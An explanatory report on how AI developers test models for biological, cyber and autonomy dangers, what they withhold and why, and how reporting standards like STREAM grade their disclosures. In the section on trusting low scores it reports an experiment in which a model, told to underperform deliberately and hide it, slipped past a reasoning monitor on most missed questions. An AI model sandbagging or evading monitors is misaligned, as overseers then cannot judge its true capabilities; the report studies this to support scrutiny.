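# How secrecy about dangerous-capability tests of AI affects outside scrutiny and entry to the field

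## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and who sees their results

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could help cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, mainly in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and autonomy. Autonomy here means a model's ability to carry out long projects on its own, especially AI research. The companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

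The developer then publishes some of the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which is released with the model and can exceed 200 pages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published at least three between the start of September and mid-November 2026. The rest of the material stays inside the company or goes to a few chosen outsiders, partly because details of a successful test could help an attacker. This practice raises the questions of whether outsiders can check developers' claims about their models, whether the missing detail weakens the case that the danger is real, and whether it reduces the number of people who can learn this work and join the field.

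### Four kinds of test

The simplest kind is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, helped write a well-known one, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory and offers four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 55.8%. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) called the test "pretty limited" because it covers only single exchanges with a model.

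An agent task gives the model tools and a job to finish. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, agents write scripts and protocols for one-off biology jobs, and Cai reported that the team had tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory. In cybersecurity, ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker likes. To test autonomy, OpenAI gives a model one graphics processor and a program that trains a small language model, and measures how much the model can speed up the training. The best human solution cuts the time by 72%.

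In red-teaming, people play the adversary and test how much the model helps them. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to work through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0, nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0. These differing ratings show that red-teaming produces expert opinion, which depends on which experts take part.

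An uplift study compares how well people do a task with a model and without it. It comes closest to showing whether the model makes a difference. OpenAI's evidence on biology includes earlier wet-lab studies, in which people worked in a real laboratory, and the company acknowledges that further wet-lab studies may change its current rating of Astra.

Anthropic ran a study similar to an uplift study, but on a harmless subject. Teams had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired biologists with people skilled in using language models; two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Every team used the model, so there was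 no control group. The evidence for uplift is that seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

Such self-reports can mislead. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them roughly four times as productive. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, suspects the estimate was too high.

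### Elicitation, baselines and what a score can settle

Any score depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do through prompting, tools and extra training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a standard test. When other testers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

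Safety training complicates these tests because a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Developers either test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, or adjust the score for refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI found that Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. The expert mark is 80%, so whether Astra passed depends on how refusals are counted. On VCT, counting refusals as correct raises Astra's score from 55.8% to 63.1%. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8% for a pre-release version.

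That expert mark is a baseline against which scores are compared, and it usually comes from people who have done the same task. For a set of 156 questions about botched laboratory procedures, OpenAI tested 12 scientists with doctorates and set the baseline at 36.4%, the level of the 80th-percentile expert. Where no such group exists, the baseline is a matter of judgement. OpenAI set baselines for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult.

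Many of these tests are rule-out tests, on which a low score is more informative than a high one. Making a weapon takes many skills. A model that clearly lacks an essential one can't supply them all, but a model that has it may still lack others. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to autonomy. Its CoBench test places a model at a past moment in the company's own systems, and the model must find the cause of a fault that engineers later traced. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

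Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has a task in which participants study measurements of RNA sequences, predict how untested ones will perform, and design better ones. Fifty-seven people from the top of the American job market in the field have tried it. Mythos 5.1 scored higher than the 90th-percentile human at prediction. Anthropic nonetheless calls the task "necessary but insufficient" for showing that a model can design new biological sequences, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon. Red-teamers had found that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the conclusion because the newer model had not improved on several of those weaknesses.

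High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects contamination, meaning that test material leaked into the training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled.

How far to trust a low score is more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but never a maximum, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. OpenAI itself describes its results as a "lower bound", and has added a newer reason for doubt. When researchers instructed Astra to do badly on a quiz about hazardous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra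 had deliberately missed. The experiment shows that the model can do this, but not whether it would without being told to.

Low scores still have some value, but how much depends on whose skill the testers have to match. Barnett and Thiergart grant that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, so if a model fails despite careful efforts to draw out its abilities, that is decent evidence that a novice using the same model would fail too. It is much weaker evidence that a state's weapons programme would fail, or a model pursuing its own aims.

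Cybersecurity is the main exception to the rule about high scores. A working attack on a current, well-defended browser is itself the danger being tested for, so success proves the capability. In biology, nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment, and the existing tests are becoming less able to rule out danger. Astra passed three of the four that OpenAI uses to judge help for novices, and the company rates the model as dangerous at that level as a precaution. In autonomy, Anthropic has stopped running its automated AI-research tests for this purpose because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. The remaining evidence is largely expert impressions and the experience of the company's own staff, which outsiders can inspect far less easily than a score.

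### From the test to the reader

A developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, links test scores to decisions. It names capability levels, or thresholds, at which a model needs stronger protection. Examples include Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026); OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with levels named High and Critical; and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an idea of the usual contents, with headings for testing standards, safeguards, outside assessors and model reports.

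Developers run most of the tests and hold nearly all the information. Two government institutes also test models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The independent evaluators are METR for autonomy, SecureBio for biology, Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour by models, and several security firms. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such groups, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Academics sometimes contribute data or advice. For example, OpenAI built one of its new biology tests on a university group's unpublished measurements. Otherwise, academics have access only to what is public.

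Astra's hacking ability is a useful result to trace from start to finish. OpenAI's own experts had the model attack a widely used browser, with access to the source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but on a version that turned out to lack some protections. After another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. At this stage the test team knew the product, the setup and the method of attack, and the software's maintainers received reports of the flaws.

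Fewer outsiders could see how the decision that followed was made. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. The company judged that Astra met this definition. Separately, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on whether the safeguards were good enough for release, and the leadership decided. Both had an internal Safeguards Report, while the public has a summary of it.

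OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026, was the first public notice that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. In a further update, it left the details of testing for the system card.

A few outsiders saw more than the public did. Irregular, a security company, ran Astra on 226 of its own challenges, and the model solved 86. SecureBio received a version of Astra with its refusals of biological requests removed. UK AISI examined how readable the model's reasoning is, but had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also showed selected third parties the three biological attack scenarios it uses to check its safeguards, but withholds them from everyone else.

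The system card, published on 3 September, included the hours, the scores and the verdict, but omitted which browser was tested, how the testers had configured it, and how the attack worked. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts reported success against both a hardened operating system and the official browser release. The targets and the effort may well have differed, but only people who know what the targets were can tell.

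Other companies divide the material differently. Google DeepMind puts full results in separate safety reports and summaries in its model cards. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, less often, a broader document such as its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models. The public version of that report has redactions, including many of the internal measures of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic relies on those measures when it says that the pace of that research has not doubled.

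METR had closer access when it assessed Mythos 5.1. It had scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten business days with the model. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. According to a footnote, METR firmed up its view using one other source of information, which it could not disclose.

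Outside readers such as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who goes through these reports as they appear, are the last to see the results. They can't simply repeat the tests, because the general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the same underlying model as Mythos with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. They can, however, read the reports closely. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the latest team exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants on one task said they could not have finished in time without the model, and no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model belonged below Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what number would have put it above.

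## What developers withhold and their reasons

The number that Mowshowitz asked for, if Anthropic has one, would not help anyone build a weapon. Other information missing from the same reports might well help, and readers cannot tell the two kinds of omission apart.

### What is usually missing

In biology, the biggest thing developers leave out is the full threat model, which describes how an attacker could cause harm. OpenAI, for example, has not published its three attack scenarios. A scenario detailed enough to test against has to cover which agent the attacker chooses and how they make and spread it, so publishing one in full would come close to publishing a plan. Test items raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a question about why a laboratory procedure failed, published with its answer, gives troubleshooting advice.

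In cybersecurity, developers withhold details of unpatched flaws and how to exploit them. OpenAI left such details out of its account of Astra's browser attack.

On autonomy, developers mostly withhold information about themselves. Anthropic could hardly publish its CoBench tasks without exposing how its systems work, and the redactions in its 2026 *Risk Report* cover figures on its research. Outsiders know even less about models that a company is testing or using but hasn't released. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 came from such models.

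Five reasons could lie behind gaps like these. They differ in how much they cover and in how soon they run out.

### Information hazards

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, used that definition and suggested how to judge the hazard in particular cases. They first ask how much the information adds to what is already widely available. A dangerous project usually needs several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest one to discover is the most hazardous to publish because publishing it removes the biggest obstacle. That piece may be a practical laboratory skill, which is seldom described in print. Information is also more dangerous when it can replace something else that attackers are short of.

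Biology tests of AI models check whether a model can remove obstacles for an attacker. An attacker who read a detailed account of a test in which the model succeeded would therefore learn which obstacles it removes, and perhaps how to get it to do so.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write in a forum post on hazardous biological information that people who study biological threats probably far outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative. They can easily think of attacks that no attacker would have come up with. A developer that pays specialists to devise attack scenarios deliberately produces such ideas.

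People can also misuse an idea without being malicious. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to allow its use for pest control, and the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in. The more people have a dangerous piece of information, the more likely it is that one of them will act on it against everyone else's judgement.

Publication is also hard to undo, and harmless information can become dangerous later. When scientists put the smallpox genome online, nobody could print an organism from its sequence. As Crawford and colleagues note, DNA printing has since become cheap and easy to use. Much of the case for secrecy rests on this risk, because a developer can publish more later but can't take back what it has released. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more careful, because underestimating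 it does more harm than overestimating it.

Developers may leave details out of a model report because they could help someone cause harm. Such details include laboratory protocols, exploit code, prompts that got round a safeguard, and the specific steps where the model's help made the difference. In cybersecurity, this reason for secrecy mostly lapses once users have installed the fix. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so the reason can last indefinitely there and even grow stronger.

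Concern about misuse doesn't justify withholding a score, the number of people in a study, whether it had a control group, or the company's verdict. These details wouldn't enable anyone to grow a virus. They help readers judge how large the hazard is, and Lewis and colleagues call this kind of information very valuable.

### Who gets the information

Lewis and colleagues argue against the common practice of placing disclosure choices on a single scale from openness to secrecy, because how hazardous a fact is depends on who learns it. One person who knows of a flaw in a bank's software can exploit it, but only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge.

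The effect of sharing a fact also depends on whether attackers could discover it themselves. A small number of sophisticated attackers probably already know a fact that is easy to discover, so sharing it widely mainly helps defenders. But when attackers are numerous and unskilled, most of them may never work out even an easy fact on their own.

This test gives different results for the historical cases that Lewis and colleagues discuss. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, to produce a virus that killed vaccinated mice. The paper prompted work on smallpox drugs. But the worst case was a smallpox virus that vaccines couldn't stop, so Lewis and colleagues would require strong reasons for disclosing a similar finding.

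Ten years later, two virologists produced evidence that H5N1 bird flu could become contagious between people, and a US advisory board recommended against publishing it. The mutations would have interested an attacker, but health agencies could also have used them to know what to look for in wild strains. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors". On that view, secrecy that hinders a human attacker also helps nature, by making dangerous wild strains harder to recognize.

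Secrecy did the most damage in a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because they believed no existing antitoxin neutralised it. That severely limited the number of groups that could work on an antidote. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it, so withholding the sequence had probably prolonged a false alarm.

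Lewis and colleagues conclude that people should disclose information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. That can mean verifying who gets access, or publishing a discovery without pointing out how someone could misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now sorts information about AI safety into tiers for a similar purpose. So even when a finding is too dangerous to publish in a model report, it may still be right to share it with SecureBio or the UK AI Security Institute.

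### Attention hazards

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a harmful possibility, even without adding detail. Bostrom argues that an attacker has to work out which of many ways to do harm are promising, and that defenders who worry publicly about their worst vulnerabilities make this easier.

Lewis and colleagues give two examples of attention to biological weapons prompting others to pursue them. When Western powers publicly renounced the weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought them useful and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

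Attention hazard can justify a developer in not saying which threat scenarios worry it most, or in not disclosing an unfamiliar route to harm, but only until the idea becomes common knowledge. The general idea that AI might help someone make a biological weapon has long been common knowledge, and developers publish test scores on it. Attention hazard therefore can't justify hiding that a company runs such tests, or how its model did.

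The claim that information is too dangerous to share is also easy to overuse, because explaining the danger usually means describing the information. Crawford and colleagues complain that people end discussions of biological risk by calling "Info hazard!", sometimes about information that is already available, and that nobody can ask them to justify it. Trying to suppress a finding after its release can make things worse, because a public dispute over whether scientists should have released it draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches the experts fear.

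### Contamination of test items

If a test's questions and answers are online, a later model may train on them, and its score will then partly measure memorization. OpenAI suspects this happened with Astra on ExploitBench.

The risk of contamination justifies keeping questions, answers and task files private while testers still use them, but it justifies very little secrecy afterward. If any of the AI-research tests that Anthropic no longer uses to judge autonomy are still private, there needs to be another reason for withholding them.

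The risk that a model could cheat on a test doesn't justify hiding how the test works. None of the public information about the Virology Capabilities Test, such as its scoring rule or the virologists' average score, would help a model cheat. Outside evaluators can also see the test questions if they agree not to share them.

In biology, developers often withhold a test question both to keep models from training on it and to keep hazardous information from spreading. One reason can lapse before the other, because a question that no longer works as a test may still teach a novice something.

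### Trade secrets

A company may also withhold information to protect its business. It can reasonably withhold its training methods, its source code and data belonging to partners, such as the gene-therapy company whose design task Anthropic used. This reason applies for as long as rivals would gain from the information, which may not be long when a company releases several models in one autumn.

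Trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding something from a regulator or an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. It is weaker still when the company is withholding the evidence for its own public claim about safety. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum affair in which the geneticist Paul Keim called it unethical to impede competing researchers for commercial motives when public health is at stake.

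Developers have a reason to withhold their elicitation methods, the tools and prompts that get the best performance from a model, because a competitor could use them immediately. But readers can't interpret a score without some idea of these methods, since better tools alone can raise it many times over. A developer could describe the effort in general terms, including the hours spent, the number of attempts and the kinds of tool used, without releasing the code.

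### National security and legal limits

Sometimes a government, rather than the developer, decides what to withhold. It can classify a finding, control its export, or ask the company to keep quiet. A request has less legal force than the other two, but a company may find it hard to refuse.

This reason covers whatever the government specifies, and it has no natural end. American policy has traditionally favored openness in science. A 1985 presidential directive, cited by Lewis and colleagues, says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to the H5N1 work, and critics have called both export control and classification inappropriate for biology.

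A restriction on one finding is no reason to hide unrelated results, and it doesn't obviously justify hiding the restriction itself. In practice, secrecy may go further. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei found no clear explanation for keeping this quiet. If that account is right, a model report could omit a government's judgement on the model it describes.

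### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic was quite open about its models' ability to find weaknesses in cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

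Publication let other people check the work. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone with the code could run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a proof of such a result, but human experts often still have to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement.

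The next findings concerned cryptography in current use, and far less about them became public. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. In the notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency revealed only that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the systems now in use. Tsai also quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that officials had briefed the company but that it couldn't share all the details yet. Prince said people should assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two older families of encryption.

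The notice was so short that it caused confusion. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the *new* methods, and nobody could tell from the NSA's wording whether the warning referred to that attack. A network operator might have concluded that the recommended replacement was the broken part.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and referred journalists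 to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the official post-quantum standards were unaffected, and they are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

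Under the rule that Lewis and colleagues propose, the case for withholding the method is strong. The botulinum researchers withheld information that defenders needed to make an antidote. In this case, defenders already have a remedy, and a bank can adopt it without knowing how the attack works. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a working method would help them immediately.

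But secrecy may not work for long. Whitehouse expects the threat to remain a matter for national security, which suggests that the most likely attackers are states. States are also the best placed to rediscover a method on their own. Two companies have already found such weaknesses independently.

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause the research itself, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied.

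Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic and Google had stopped, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic stopped in October, and both said Google had effectively stopped in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and getting the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

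*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the secrecy but objects to slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and prepare for it. But she argues that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories.

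Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said in Geo News, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

A pause protects against theft in a way that careful disclosure can't, because nobody can steal a method that nobody has worked out. The value of that protection depends on the companies' security, which outsiders can't judge. The time scales count against a long pause. One source in Geo News put Anthropic's lost time at nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Britain's deadline for switching its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If those estimates are even roughly right, other countries' models will catch up long before the switch is complete, and in the meantime a pause keeps American researchers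 from learning how serious the weaknesses are. Goldwasser's distinction between withholding a method and stopping the work seems right here.

### Gaps with more than one reason

Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain why they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The dates might help a foreign agency estimate how hard the attack is to find. They would also show competitors how quickly the unreleased models were improving, and show customers how long the companies knew before the public did. The statement cites Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, and does not mention a pause.

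Anthropic's redacted measures of its own research speed are likewise both commercially sensitive and evidence about risk. They would show competitors how much work the company gets out of its models, and Anthropic's public claim about the pace of that research rests on them. A company can, without being dishonest, have a sound commercial reason for a redaction that also removes the evidence for a safety claim. A reader who sees only the blacked-out line can't tell which consideration led to the redaction.

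How long a developer withholds details can sometimes help readers tell its reasons apart. OpenAI had good grounds for leaving out the browser's name and the method of attack while the flaws were unrepaired. If the details are still missing long after users have installed the repairs, the original flaws no longer explain the omission. The company might be protecting its testing tools, or the technique might work on other software. Readers can make this inference only if they know when the repair came out, which requires at least the product's name.

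Scrutiny is harder still when outsiders don't know that anything has been withheld. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026), published on 28 November, discussed speculation that AI companies were withholding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish. Cook, a mathematics consultant, gave a reason to suspect that they weren't. The NSA's notice came out four days later, and if Geo News's sources are right, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

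## What a reader can check in a published report

Readers can spot omissions more easily if they have a list of what a model report should contain. In August 2025 eight researchers, most of them from METR, SecureBio and the British research institute GovAI, published such a list for biological and chemical tests. Two months later three of them used it to grade reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

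### The STREAM standard

The list is called STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). They built it on an earlier checklist by one of the group and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to scored tests, such as question benchmarks. They offer only preliminary advice for uplift studies and do not claim that the list is sufficient for red-teaming.

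The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model behind each test, the scores that would count as strong evidence, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software marked the answers |
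| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored and what help they had, or a reason for having no such group |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreement among them |

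Some of the criteria are alternatives, so a single test usually has to meet at most 23 of them. For example, the three criteria on automatic graders don't apply if people marked the answers.

For each criterion, a report earns one point for full credit, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. For margins of error, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar figure, and full credit also requires stating how many times the testers ran the test. For elicitation, the minimum is a description of how the company prompted the model and which tools it provided. Full credit requires much more, including how the testers designed the prompts and what limits they set on time or computing. Graders score each test separately but apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report.

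McCaslin and colleagues think a report must earn full marks on every applicable criterion to give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny. They award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

A low score may not mean that a company is being secretive. Graders count only what is in the report, so a company that uses a public benchmark but leaves out the published human scores loses points, even though anyone can look those scores up. But information hazards alone can't explain a low score, because a company can score well without publishing anything dangerous. It can black out parts of a sample question, and it can keep sensitive details private if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

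The main limit of the STREAM standard is that it grades only the reporting of a test, not the test's quality. A company could get full marks for a clear account of a test that was far too easy, with a badly chosen comparison group and a wrong conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They want a biologist who reads the report to be able to see that the test was too easy.

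STREAM also depends on companies' honesty. One criterion requires a company to disclose any change it made to someone else's test. If the company doesn't disclose a change, a grader has no way to know to deduct a point.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so no company could have written its report to meet the criteria. The three reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published nothing on their main models, or too little to grade.

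For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently and noted the passages that supported each grade. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers sent their draft grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them. STREAM's designers had tried to leave little room for personal judgement, but Reed and colleagues, who were among them, found it unavoidable.

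No report came close to meeting all the criteria. If half points count as full points, the o3 report's account of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Companies were also inconsistent within a single report. For example, OpenAI's account of another o3 test, which used long written answers, met 8 of 22.

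Taken together, the reports did better. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in one report met the minimum, and for eight, at least one test fully satisfied the criterion. Each company could therefore have improved its report a good deal by copying its competitors, which had already published much of the kind of information it lacked.

In the Gemini report, for example, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google DeepMind had omitted the experts' scores, but any reader who knew where to look could have found them.

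None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and saying which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that concerns about misuse, contamination or competitors may explain the first two gaps, although a single question with the pathogen's name blacked out would carry little risk.

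Those reasons don't explain why companies didn't say what evidence would have changed their minds. Some may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is hard to turn into a rule in advance. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how it would combine their results. Reed and colleagues want companies to publish at least an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, and would let companies revise it later. Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic for a number of this kind in November 2026.

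These grades describe how three of the more open companies reported one kind of test in one season. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had been getting more detailed.

### How an answer format hid a difference

One gap in the o3 report made the model look no better than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test in a single-answer format, in which the model picks one correct statement from a list. Both models scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both in the format it recommends, which requires picking every true statement and no false ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

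Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, the point at which better models stop scoring higher. The harder format can separate models of similar ability because it requires every statement in a question to be judged correctly. If each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently, a model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). At 85%, the figure is 44%, so a four-point difference on single statements becomes a nine-point difference on whole questions.

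The nine-point difference between the models is probably not due to chance alone. If both models answered all 322 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 16.5 points.

The answer format may not account for the whole discrepancy, because OpenAI also used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring established advice. OpenAI told readers that it had used the single-answer format, but it didn't warn them that this format could hide progress. It was clearer about ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open answers, and it explained that change well.

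The easier format hid o3's lead over its predecessor, and it can also make o3's lead over virologists look larger than it is. The virologists took the harder version and averaged 22.1%. Comparing that with o3's 59% on the easier version makes the model look 2.7 times as good as an expert. On the harder version, o3 scored 44%, twice the experts' average.

### A private test with 33 questions

One test in the Opus 4 report is a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" that outsiders could not look up. According to the report, the questions cover biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway".

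Suppose a model answers 20 of the 33 questions correctly, or about 60%. The score has a wide margin of error because these are a small sample of the similar questions the testers could have asked. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 33, or about 0.085. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 17 points, so the model's true success rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. With 322 questions, the margin would be about 5 points.

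Comparing two models on a test of only 33 questions is even harder. If both score around 60% and their errors are independent, their scores would have to differ by about 24 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Running the test again wouldn't help much, because the questions would be the same.

A reader can calculate a confidence interval from only the score and the number of questions, and companies could report it themselves. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may not be any better.

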